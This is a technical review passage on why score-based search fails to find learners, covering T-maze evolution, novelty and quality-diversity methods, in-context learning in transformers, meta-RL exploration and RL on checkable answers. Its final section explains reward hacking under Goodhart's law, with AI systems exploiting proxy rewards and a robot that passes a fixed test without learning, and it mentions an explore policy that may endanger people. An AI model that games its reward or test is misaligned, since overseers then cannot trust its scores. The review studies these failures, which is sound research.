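In the lecture slides *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics*, Doncieux (2014) points out that a fitness function both defines the goal and guides the search. Total reward defines the goal of a T-maze well, because the top scorer is a learner, but it may still guide the search badly. Doncieux uses the term "process helper" for a change that makes the search easier without changing which solution is best. Only some of these helpers rely on knowledge of how to solve the task.

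The objection in its general form is almost impossible to refute, because once somebody has found a route to learning, anyone can write a score that rises along it. The useful test is how much of the route the designer has to know in advance. Tonelli and Mouret (2011), in *On the Relationships between Synaptic Plasticity and Generative Systems*, observe that researchers have to carefully tailor most fitness functions for plastic networks to make learning attractive, whereas an ideal function would follow directly from the task.

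### Making varied behaviour pay

Soltoggio and Jones changed the maze and kept total reward as the score. They began with the preliminary task described earlier, which was neutral towards varied behaviour, and a second version in which each visit used up part of the 0.2 bonus at that end. If $d_k(t)$ is the shortfall at end *k* on trial *t*, the robot earned $0.2-d_k(t)$ there, and the shortfall then changed as follows:

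$$d_k(t+1)=\begin{cases}0.1 & \text{if the robot visited end } k\\ 0.5\,d_k(t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A robot that always goes to the same end scores 0.2 on the first trip and 0.1 on each later one, or 20.1 points over 200 trials. Alternating between two ends scores 30.1, choosing ends at random about 32, and visiting all four in turn 37.55. Varying behaviour now raises the score, even when the variation is small.

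For each version, Soltoggio and Jones evolved 30 populations of 800 controllers for 100 generations. They then moved all the populations to the maze with a large reward that changes place, so both groups now had the same maze and the same score. Over the next 400 generations, the populations that had evolved varied behaviour evolved learning faster. Soltoggio and Jones show median curves but give no speed-up factor or statistical test, so it is hard to tell how much faster.

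The result surprised them because the best possible controller explores on only about 10 of its 200 trials, so a robot with a fixed route already behaves more like it than one that keeps changing ends. They suggest that the hard part is being able to turn both ways at all, which the neutral maze never required. But the varied robots relied on their swinging weights, so they also brought working plasticity to the new maze, which could also explain the result. The experiment can't separate the two advantages.

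In a second experiment, Soltoggio and Jones added depletion to the reward maze itself and raised the large reward to 1.1 so that the maximum score stayed the same. Under their depletion rule, a fixed route averages about 65 points and random turning about 77, whereas both earned 80 without depletion. A full learner still earns about 195. Over 1,000 generations, more of the 30 runs reached high scores with depletion than without it, although scores were lower for the first hundred generations. When they added modulatory neurons, evolution was much faster in both mazes, and the maze with depletion kept its advantage.

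This is good evidence for the objection. Ordinary selection by score did better once the maze gave robots a reason to vary their turns, and the best policy was still to learn. But Soltoggio and Jones had to guess that varied turning was what was missing. They took the idea from novelty search, though their maze rewards a robot for varying its own behaviour over its lifetime rather than for differing from other robots.

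A designer can also change which trials count. In 2014, Coleman, Blair and Clune, in *Automated Generation of Environments to Test the General Learning Capabilities*, had a program generate random environments and scored only an agent's last trial in each, so exploring in earlier trials did not lower its score. Each agent had *N* trials in each of *N* environments. Plastic networks beat fixed-weight ones in nearly all the harder settings, but all the networks did much worse as *N* rose above four.

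*N* trials are also just enough for an agent to try *N* ready-made behaviours in turn and keep the one that works. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that evolved agents in earlier work frequently did this. They did not compare their scoring with a total over all trials, so the experiment doesn't show how much their scoring helps evolution.

*Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development* (2017) describes robots in a double T-maze with a time delay. Unlike Soltoggio and Jones's robots, these could use their relation to the maze, such as where they stood, as a memory. They always evolved reactive strategies that did so, and these strategies helped cognitive abilities develop later. Whether a simple strategy hinders later development therefore depends partly on what the robot can do with its body.

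### Rewarding the parts of a learner

Another remedy is to add a second score for an ability that the task does not yet reward. In *With a little help from selection pressures*, Ollion, Pinville and Doncieux (2012) hypothesized that a score for completing a memory task does not necessarily reward the steps that lead to memory. They added an objective that rewards a controller for having a memory, however the network stores it, and tested this in a T-maze that required working memory.

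Such methods usually keep the two scores separate. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, and the program prefers controllers that no other dominates. In the earlier memory task, a robot that turns left only after signal A scores the same as one that always turns right. If remembering a signal earns a point on the second score, the robot that responds to A dominates the one that always turns right, so selection now favors it. A robot that turns left only after B scores far lower on the task, but the robot that always turns right doesn't dominate it, because always turning right earns no point for memory.

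The designer needs to know that the task requires memory, but not how a network would use it. To reward subgoals, the designer needs to know more about the solution. In Avida, the experimenters could reward simpler logic functions as steps towards EQU because they knew how such functions combine. In a T-maze, a plausible subgoal would be to change arms after a small reward. Suppose each such change earns one extra point in the 100 trials of the first worked example. A robot that alternates between the arms regardless of reward still scores 60 and gains about 50 for its changes, for a total of about 110. The full learner makes only one or two such changes and scores about 100. The bonus was meant to help the search, but it makes the best solution one that doesn't learn.

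Doncieux describes a way to get subgoals without guessing them. The program takes a successful robot from an earlier run and traces its unsuccessful ancestors. It gives each recorded experience the average reward of the robots that had it. An experience shared by the successful robot and one failed ancestor gets 0.5, while one that only the successful robot had gets 1. In a new but similar task, the program uses the highest value among a robot's experiences as an extra objective. This could save a lot of work on the second task, but it can't help with the first because it requires a robot that has already evolved to succeed.

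### Encodings that repeat what works

Selecting on the same score can also produce different robots if the genome encodes networks differently. The problem here is that evolved controllers can be brittle. Pinville, Koos and colleagues note in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that experimenters test controllers in one or a few environments, which doesn't guarantee good performance in others. Tonelli and Mouret pointed out in 2011 that every successful T-maze controller has met both reward positions during evolution, so it may not have evolved to learn, and may only pick one of two built-in behaviours.

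Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, tested for more general learning by simulating a Skinner box, the cage in which psychologists teach animals to press levers. The box had four lights and four levers, with one correct lever for each light. Since several lights could share a lever, there were 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments. They measured fitness on only a few of these, giving the network 90 attempts to learn each one from reward and punishment. After evolution, they tested the best network on all 256.

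If the fitness function uses a single assignment, a network can score perfectly with fixed wiring from each light to its lever. Averaged over all 256 assignments, the same network would get only one light in four right.

In a direct encoding, evolution sets each connection separately, so a learning mechanism may have to evolve for each light in turn. In the map-based encoding, the genome describes groups of identical neurons, and every neuron in a group gets the same pattern of connections. A mechanism that lets reward correct the response to one light therefore appears for all four lights.

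The direct encoding needed at least six assignments in the fitness function to produce the general learning ability that the map-based encoding reached with two. A third encoding, which computes each connection from the positions of its neurons, fell in between. Under every encoding, networks with more symmetries tended to learn better, although some regular networks learned poorly.

The saving matters because nobody can test every case in a larger problem. Five lights and five levers allow 3,125 assignments, and eight of each allow almost 17 million. In a 1990 experiment by Chalmers that Tonelli and Mouret describe, evolution needed at least 10 of 30 possible tasks to produce a learning rule that worked on new tasks.

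The score is therefore not the only cause of brittleness. But all the runs also used novelty as a second objective, so they don't show that a regular encoding lets selection by score alone escape a fixed habit. Risi and Stanley's T-maze experiment comes closer, because it used only the ordinary score and the encoding determined whether evolution solved the maze.

A regular encoding might help in the T-maze for another reason. If it treated left and right alike, a mutation that produced the one-way switcher would also produce the full learner. The designer would have to know that the two arms deserve the same treatment, as they do in a T-maze. In a task without that symmetry, the encoding would hinder evolution. Tonelli and Mouret warned in 2011 that the more regular a network is, the harder it is to tune a single connection.

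### Diversity as a second objective

Mouret and Doncieux (2012) kept the fitness score and added a second objective for behaving differently from the rest of the population. For a controller *X* in a population of *N*, Doncieux gives the second objective as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} d(X,Y_j)$$

where *d* is the distance between two behaviours. There is no archive, so only the current population counts. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, report that the approach has improved performance on many tasks, especially in evolutionary robotics. It doesn't cure brittleness, however. In the group's ball-collecting experiment, Doncieux changed only the walls of the arena and concluded that a successful robot "doesn't understand what it is doing".

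The eight-trial T-maze from the discussion of novelty search shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. In a population of nine robots that always turn left and one reversed learner, the left-turners score 4.8 with a diversity of 0.4, and the reversed learner scores 3.2 with a diversity of 3.6. Neither dominates the other, so the reversed learner has a good chance of surviving. If one left-turner then mutates into a robot that always turns right, the mutant scores 4.8 with a diversity of 6.8. It dominates the reversed learner, even though the learner's own score and diversity have not changed.

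Meyerson and Miikkulainen analyse a closely related problem with four solutions at positions 0, 10, 11 and 21 on a line. The middle two score much higher than the outer two, and the program must delete one of the four. Three common ways of combining novelty and fitness all delete the solution at 11, which scores slightly lower than its neighbour at 10. But if the last solution moves from 21 to 22, which makes it slightly more novel, all three instead delete the solution at 0, the only one at that end of the line.

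Their remedy is to let a solution lose only to better ones that behave similarly. The effect of *x* on *y* is

$$e(x,y)=f(x)-f(y)-d(x,y)$$

where *f* is fitness and *d* is the distance between the two behaviours, multiplied by a weight *w* that the designer can set. Solution *x* dominates *y* if *e* is zero or more. In the eight-trial maze, both fixed habits outscore the reversed learner by 1.6 and differ from it on four trials. They dominate it only if 1.6 − 4*w* is at least zero, so with any *w* above 0.4 the reversed learner is safe from both, however many of them there are.

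Meyerson and Miikkulainen tested the method on an artificial landscape in which a population had to keep two stepping stones and combine them by crossover. Over ten runs, the best fitness averaged 22.41, compared with 6.49 for novelty search and 2.55 for selection by fitness alone. This partly supports the objection, because fitness improved the search when solutions competed locally. But the method still selected half of the population by novelty alone, and the researchers had built the useful stepping stones into the landscape.

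The advantage also depended on the scale of the descriptor. Stretching one dimension of behaviour by a factor of 100 lowered the average to 9.57, about the same as for novelty search. A version that adjusted *w* during the run reached 15.68. The designer of such a method needs both a good descriptor and a reasonable conversion between points of fitness and units of behaviour.

### One champion for each kind of behaviour

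Quality diversity methods search for many different behaviours and the best example of each. The simplest is MAP-Elites, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes. The designer divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells, and the program places some random solutions in it. The program then picks a random solution from the grid, mutates it, tests the offspring and finds the cell for its behaviour. The offspring takes the cell if the cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score.

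A reversed learner and a robot that always turns left would normally occupy different cells and so not compete. This can help in the four-bit trap. Suppose there is one cell for each number of ones, and each mutation flips one digit. Starting from 0000, which scores 3, the program keeps 0100 even though it scores only 2, because its cell is empty. The program reaches 1111 after about 26 steps on average, compared with 101 for the Metropolis algorithm in the earlier example.

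Now suppose the designer uses only two cells, one for strings that begin with 0 and one for strings that begin with 1. Each cell is then a smaller deceptive problem. The program puts 0000 in the first cell and 1000 in the second and keeps them forever, because every single flip of either string produces one that scores no higher than the one already in its cell.

In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) found the same dependence in simulated robots. They ran 15 versions of the search 20 times each in three mazes, two of them long and full of dead ends. One descriptor recorded where the robot finished. The other divided the run into five parts and recorded which way the robot mostly faced in each, for a total of 1,024 possible behaviours.

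In both hard mazes, every method that used the final position made significantly more progress than selection by distance to the goal, while every method that used only the direction did significantly worse. In the harder maze, only one direction-based method found any solutions, and it found two in 20 runs. Adding diversity to a score can therefore be worse than using the score alone.

When the behaviour descriptor was the robot's final position, one of the best methods was novelty search with local competition, which compares a robot's score only with those of its 20 nearest neighbours in behaviour. It did at least as well as pure novelty search. Pugh and colleagues also improved MAP-Elites by adding a second place to each cell and giving lower-scoring newcomers a 30% chance of taking it. Strict competition within cells had been eliminating useful intermediates even when the descriptor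 was good.

These results favour a narrower objection. A score that is misleading across the whole maze can still help compare robots that end up in the same place. But deciding what counts as "the same place" remains difficult. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) calls choosing a success condition, a fitness function and a descriptor the main difficulty in designing one variant of MAP-Elites. Because this choice "requires expert input", the researchers sampled different fitness functions and descriptors instead. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) considers quality diversity effective in deceptive landscapes, but it too says that expert users define the descriptors.

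### When quality diversity provably helps

Mathematical results on these methods are recent. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) identifies only one earlier analysis of their running time. A search can fill its grid long before the solutions in it are good, and the paper distinguishes the time a simple MAP-Elites needs to fill every cell from the times it needs to find the best solution overall and the best solution in every cell.

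*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) proves that, when the task is to choose *k* items out of *n*, MAP-Elites finds a set that scores at least 63% of the maximum, provided that adding an item never lowers the score and each item adds less as the set grows. The expected time to find such a set grows no faster than *n*²(log *n* + *k*).

The proof follows the program from cell to cell in the grid, which has one cell for each size of set. Larger sets with higher scores can't displace a good set of three items from its cell, so it stays there until the program happens to pick it and add the most valuable missing item. This takes at most e*n*(*n* + 1) steps on average. With *n* = 100 items to choose from, that is about 27,500 steps for each item added, while there are 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

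A T-maze learner breaks both conditions, because parts that are harmful or useless alone can become valuable as others are added. A more general version of the theorem covers items that depend on one another and guarantees a share of 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score, where γ is 1 when returns diminish and falls towards 0 as items become more dependent. At γ = 0.1, the guaranteed share is below 10%. If no part of a learner improved the score without the others, γ would be 0 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

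## Learning versus memorising in networks trained by gradient descent

Every search described so far tests whole candidates and keeps some. Engineers instead train most neural networks by gradient descent. They keep a single network, calculate how a tiny change in each weight would alter its error on some training data, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. No network competes with another, so the trap might not exist here.

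### Following the slope

A small calculation suggests that gradient descent can also reject the steps that lead to learning. Suppose a robot is in the hypothetical maze where the large reward leaves the left arm for only five of 100 trials. It always returns to an arm after a large reward and changes arms with probability *s* after a small one, and only *s* can be adjusted. With *s* = 0, the robot always turns left and scores 96. Raising *s* to 0.001 lowers its expected score by almost 0.2 points, so gradient descent pushes *s* back to zero.

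The expected score is lowest near *s* = 0.06, a little further from the habit, and rises from there to the full learner's 98.4. The hesitant learner, at *s* = 0.1, is already past this minimum. Selection would remove it because its competitors score higher. Gradient descent compares a network only with slightly altered versions of itself, so it would turn the hesitant learner into a full one because the score rises from its starting point.

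Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and gradient descent gets stuck on a habit only if no combination of small changes to them improves performance. That condition is hard to meet, but changes that improve performance do not necessarily lead to learning.

Evolution strategies, a family of methods between evolution and gradient descent, show what following a slope adds in so many dimensions. They make random variants of a network, as evolution does, but they don't pick a winner. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, used one to train language models of 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles and arithmetic problems. In each round they made 30 variants, scored them all, and changed the parent model by

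$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *N* is the number of variants, *α* is the step size, $\epsilon_i$ is the random change that produced variant *i*, and $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations that variant's score is above or below the average. For long stretches of training, every variant scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. During those stretches, an elitist method would have rejected all 30 variants and left the parent unchanged.

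Invented numbers show how this is possible. Suppose a large random change lowers every variant's score by five points because it disturbs a model that already works, and the slope adds or subtracts up to one point. The variants then score between four and six points below the parent. Those that score four points below it still lie in the uphill direction. A step a tenth as long in that direction gains a tenth of a point from the slope. If the drop from the disturbance grows with the square of the distance, the shorter step causes only a hundredth of the five-point drop, or 0.05 points. The parent's score therefore rises by 0.05 points overall.

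Averaging also helps. When Dailey and colleagues took a short step towards the best variant alone, the model still improved, but less. In their analysis, averaging 30 variants preserves the expected movement up the slope and cuts the random sideways movement by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. Low scorers therefore contribute information that selection would throw away. The method still relies on local differences in score, and the experiment doesn't show that it could cross a wide valley.

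Starting from a pretrained network probably makes the search easier. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch with evolution strategies required large populations, whereas earlier work on pretrained models had used only about a hundred variants per step. The T-maze populations began as random networks, with none of the parts of a learner.

### In-context learning

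Language models are the strongest counterexample to the idea that learning needs special encouragement. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that their model GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. They had trained it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, stress that nobody had designed the architecture or the training objective for this ability.

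Blynel's T-maze robots also adapted without changing their weights, but this kind of adaptation is much easier to acquire by training on next-token prediction than by selecting on total reward in a maze. Next-token prediction gives an error for every token, and the error falls smoothly as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one. Even being slightly better than chance at reusing a name from earlier in the passage lowers a network's error. The network also never has to perform worse to get information, because the examples are in the text whatever it predicts.

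Networks trained by gradient descent don't always learn from context; they can also memorise. To find out which strategy a network adopts, researchers have built small tasks that can be solved either way.

Chan and colleagues trained a network on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image that the network had to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy its label from there. After training, they tested for in-context learning with unfamiliar characters, randomly labelled 0 or 1 in each sequence. They tested memory with familiar characters that had not appeared earlier in the sequence.

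In-context learning became stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of characters increased from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. It also became stronger when a character could have several labels, with one label used throughout each sequence. More varied handwriting helped too, which surprised the researchers because it makes characters harder to recognise. The variation apparently hindered memorising more than it hindered copying.

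When all characters were equally common, the networks were good at either memorising characters or learning them from context, but not both. When some characters were much more common than others, in proportions close to those of words in natural language, the networks memorised the most common characters and learned the others from context. In-context learning also depended on the network's architecture. Transformers, such as GPT-3, can look back directly at any earlier item in a sequence. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never learned in context on the same data, so gradient descent alone is not enough to produce in-context learning.

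### Stable and changing tasks

A character whose label never changes resembles a reward that never moves, because in both cases the same response is always right. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) made the comparison with evolution explicit in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. They varied how quickly the correct answers changed during training and how accurate the examples in the prompt were. In one task, each character had one of two labels, which could flip from one training step to the next. In the other, the network received ten points on a wave and had to predict another, while the wave's height and position drifted.

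Prompts that contradicted the current training task were used to test whether a network learned from the prompt or relied on memory. Networks trained on stable tasks mostly answered from memory, while those trained on changing tasks followed the prompt if its examples were reliable. Similarly, a fixed habit does well in the T-maze when the reward seldom moves.

In the wave task with moderate stability, networks first relied on their weights and only later switched to the prompt. Gradient descent thus led them from a fixed response to learning, which selection by score often fails to do in a T-maze. In the character task with fixed labels, networks used the prompt first and later relied on memory. Ku and colleagues conclude that the strategy that is easier to acquire appears first, even if the other is better in the long run.

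This exposes a weakness in the comparison with T-mazes. Always turning left is about the simplest thing a robot can do, while memorising the labels of thousands of characters takes a network a long time. The network can learn to copy from the prompt before it has memorised much, so there may be no established strategy that copying has to outperform.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many different tasks a network has to see in training to solve new ones. Each task was defined by eight hidden coefficients. The prompt gave up to 16 example inputs with their outputs, plus some noise, and the network had to predict the next output. The researchers compared its predictions with those of two ideal methods. The first assumes that the coefficients are one of the sets used in training,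 and it has the lowest possible training error. The second, ridge regression, estimates the coefficients from the examples alone and is the best method for new tasks.

With few training tasks, the network behaved like the first method and failed on new tasks, but somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks it switched to behaving like ridge regression. More data from the same training tasks made the network worse at new tasks below this threshold and better above it. Training a smaller network for four times as many steps didn't move its threshold, so unfinished training is unlikely to explain the result.

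Above the threshold, gradient descent arrives at the general learner even though a method tied to the training tasks has the lowest training error. This is almost the reverse of the T-maze, where the learner has the highest score and selection may still miss it. Something other than low training error must therefore favour the general learner, and Raventós and colleagues suspect an implicit form of regularisation, a pressure towards simpler solutions. Adding an explicit penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while making a small network larger raised it.

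### Learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded as memorising slowly replaced it. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying from the prompt would have kept working. The training error fell the whole time, so tracking it alone would not have revealed that in-context learning was fading.

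In-context learning also faded in networks of different depths, and when the researchers replaced the characters with items from a language model's vocabulary. More characters slowed the decline, and a moderately uneven distribution of characters delayed it, but a very uneven one prevented in-context learning from appearing at all. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline for as long as the researchers trained the networks, which suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of labels. They did not test large language models, but they suggest that the many rare words in natural language could explain why nobody had reported such fading in those models.

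In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, too, inborn connections could eventually replace learned ones when the solution never changed. But their learners lost fitness with each guess, and it is less clear what disadvantage a transformer faces when it learns from its prompt. Singh and colleagues propose that copying from the prompt is always slightly imprecise, because the network never puts all its attention on the matching example, so memorising can reach a lower error in the end.

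Later work confirms the fading but does not settle its cause. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports it for the regression problem when there are few training tasks. The network first improves on new tasks, then overfits to the training tasks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the fading mathematically for models that cannot develop new internal circuits. Competition between circuits may therefore contribute to the fading in transformers, but fading can occur without it.

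In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the circuits of a two-layer transformer. The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid. The network had memorised which label belonged to a character, but it output that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. The second layer, which copied a label to the output, hardly changed during the transition. The first layer's function changed, and this altered how the network determined which label to copy.

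The two strategies therefore competed for the first layer and shared the second. As a result, in-context learning was easier to acquire when memorising was also possible. When the researchers changed the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly if they gave it a second layer from a network that had finished training on the ordinary data.

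A stricter test used second layers from networks that had been trained only on data favouring the hybrid strategy and had never learned in context. Layers taken from the middle of that training, after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences, helped a new network learn in context, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, switching back to the ordinary data no longer produced in-context learning.

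In evolutionary terms, partial memorisation was a stepping stone to learning, but complete memorisation was a trap. A robot's fixed habit, usually treated as an obstacle to learning, may also help at first. A robot that always turns left can already drive down corridors and turn without crashing, and a learner needs both skills. Whether the habit helps or hinders may depend on how early the search begins to move away from it.

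Singh and colleagues also found a way to make in-context learning last. They changed the data so that the prompt contained exactly the same image as the one to be labelled, rather than another drawing of the same character. This removed the disadvantage of copying, which also developed faster, so copying prevailed. The change also worked in a 12-layer network.

### Agents that learn not to explore

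None of these networks had to act to get information, but an agent in a maze does. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that gradient-based training of such agents can fail in much the same way as evolution. They studied meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many environments so that it can adapt to a new one within a few episodes by remembering what happened in earlier episodes. The usual methods maximise total reward over all episodes, as T-maze experiments do.

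They argue that training goes wrong when exploring lowers reward at first and raises it later only if the agent reliably uses what it finds. An untrained agent can't do that, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then makes exploration rarer, and the agent never gets the experience it needs to learn to use its discoveries.

Norman and Clune's simplest task is a row of slot-machine arms with 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. The others pay 0 on average, but in most environments at least one pays much more than 0.5, and the agent has to find it. A standard method called RL² got stuck in four of five training runs, pulling the first arm every time for a total of 50. Their own method averaged a total of 127.7. It explored for about ten pulls, earning almost nothing, and then earned roughly 1.4 per pull. An agent that explored equally well but then chose the best arm on fewer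 than about 40% of the later pulls, and chose at random on the rest, would have scored below 50.

The control condition makes this good evidence. When the first arm gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, RL² learned to explore, did well, and collected more reward, even though the change only lowered the rewards available.

Two other tasks had the same structure. In the "dark treasure rooms", an agent moves blindly over a grid of hidden items, each worth between −4 and 2 points. Collecting an unknown item loses the agent one point on average. Only a third of the items are worth collecting again, and these give an average of one point each, so exploring raises the total score only if the agent comes back to its good finds more than three times. In the "ray mazes", the agent sees three reward locations through distance sensors but can't tell which are good. Each has a 30% chance of giving +1 and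 otherwise gives −1.

| Method | Slot machines | Treasure rooms | Ray mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not included | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not included | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In the ray mazes, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, which avoids every penalty but earns no reward. The best possible average in these mazes is at most 0.64. HyperX gives agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states during training, somewhat as novelty search might, but the bonus is gradually withdrawn and wasn't enough. In the treasure rooms, all three standard methods did reasonably well when no item had a negative value.

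First-Explore trains two policies, or ways of choosing actions, within one network. The exploit policy learns from episodes in which it matches or beats the best result so far. The explore policy learns from episodes after which the exploit policy does better than before, however little reward the exploratory episodes themselves earn. The researchers combine the two policies only after training, trying different numbers of exploratory episodes to find the number that gives the highest total reward.

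The goal of First-Explore is still total reward, but that total no longer guides the training. Coleman and colleagues did something similar when they scored only an agent's last trial. Both methods require the designer to know something about the solution, which for First-Explore is that it consists of exploring and then exploiting. First-Explore also beat the standard methods in tasks that were not deceptive, so some of its advantage must come from something other than overcoming deception.

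The explore policy can also be unsafe, because its training does not discourage it from incurring penalties. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that endangers people while trying out a recipe. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the explore policy. Another limitation is that the policy explores only to improve the next exploit episode, so it may pass over a first step that helps only after further exploration.

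### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether this gives models new reasoning abilities or only makes them better at finding solutions they could already produce.

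Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With one attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning beat the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

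With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. For 24 of 25 such problems in one set, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every *k*.

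A model can lose a rare ability during training. Suppose it solves a problem in 1% of attempts. In 256 attempts it has a 92% chance of at least one success, so the problem counts as solvable. But if training samples only eight attempts, as in most of Yue and colleagues' own runs, there is a 92% chance that all of them fail and leave nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies such rarely solved problems as fragile, and proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them while training it normally on the rest.

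This differs from the T-maze trap, where a reversed learner scores badly and selection removes it. Here the reward favours the correct solution, which earns full reward whenever the model produces it. The solution can still disappear because the model seldom produces it.

There is also good evidence that models gain abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some from a benchmark not used in training. Over time, these gains were increasingly offset as the model stopped solving other problems. Pass@256 can therefore fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. Training only on problems where all eight sampled attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on problems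 with higher success rates could lower it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning improves simple steps the model can already manage, which makes longer chains of those steps possible. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts and has a 78% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. The two sides of the debate could still disagree about whether this is a new ability or an improvement in an old one. The process resembles the Avida experiments, in which rewards for simple functions allowed a complex one to evolve.

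Evidence about the models' internal representations is still limited in scope. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic. This supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion for arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out that models combine existing steps in new ways.

Results also vary with the length of training and the choice of task. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites the ProRL project, in which models kept solving new problems in some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but levelled off in others. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training could take a model past its base. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base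 model still scored higher at large *k*.

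## Scores as proxies in AI training

A program that checks answers gives a trick or a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning, so training may well produce the trick. The T-maze has a different problem, because the learner there has the best score but is hard for selection to reach. The two problems are easy to confuse, since either can leave a developer with a system that scores well but fails when conditions change.

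### A wrong target or a misleading route

The first problem is Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured score without a matching improvement in what its designer wanted. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites a 2022 formal analysis that found that capable systems can generally exploit a proxy reward. The second problem is deception, where the right solution has the highest score but following increases in the score leads away from it.

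A T-maze can have either problem. Suppose an experimenter saves effort by using the same schedule in every lifetime, with the large reward on the left for 50 trials and then on the right for 50. A robot that turns left 50 times and then right 50 times, whatever it finds, scores a perfect 100. The full learner has to discover that the reward has moved, so it scores 99.2. If selection keeps the robot that ignores what it finds, selection has worked as intended and the test is at fault. In the earlier maze, where the large reward is on the left for 95 of 100 trials, the full learner has the top score, but selection may still settle on always turning left.

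| Maze | Controller | Score when tested | Score after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same schedule every lifetime | Timetable robot | 100 | 20 |
| Same schedule every lifetime | Full learner | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Reward nearly always on the left | Always turns left | 96 | 20 |
| Reward nearly always on the left | Full learner | 98.4 | 99.2 |

The change in the first maze reverses the schedule, and the change in the second permanently moves the large reward to the right. Both selected robots are brittle, and their scores fall to 20 points after the change. An experimenter who saw only the selected robots could not tell which problem had produced them. Scoring a learner in the original maze would show which it was, because the learner scores lower than the timetable robot in the first maze and higher than the fixed-habit robot in the second. AI developers can seldom run this check because they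 usually don't have the system they want available to score.

The two mazes need different remedies. A more thorough search would find the learner in the second maze, but in the first it would only find the timetable robot more reliably, so the first maze needs a better test.

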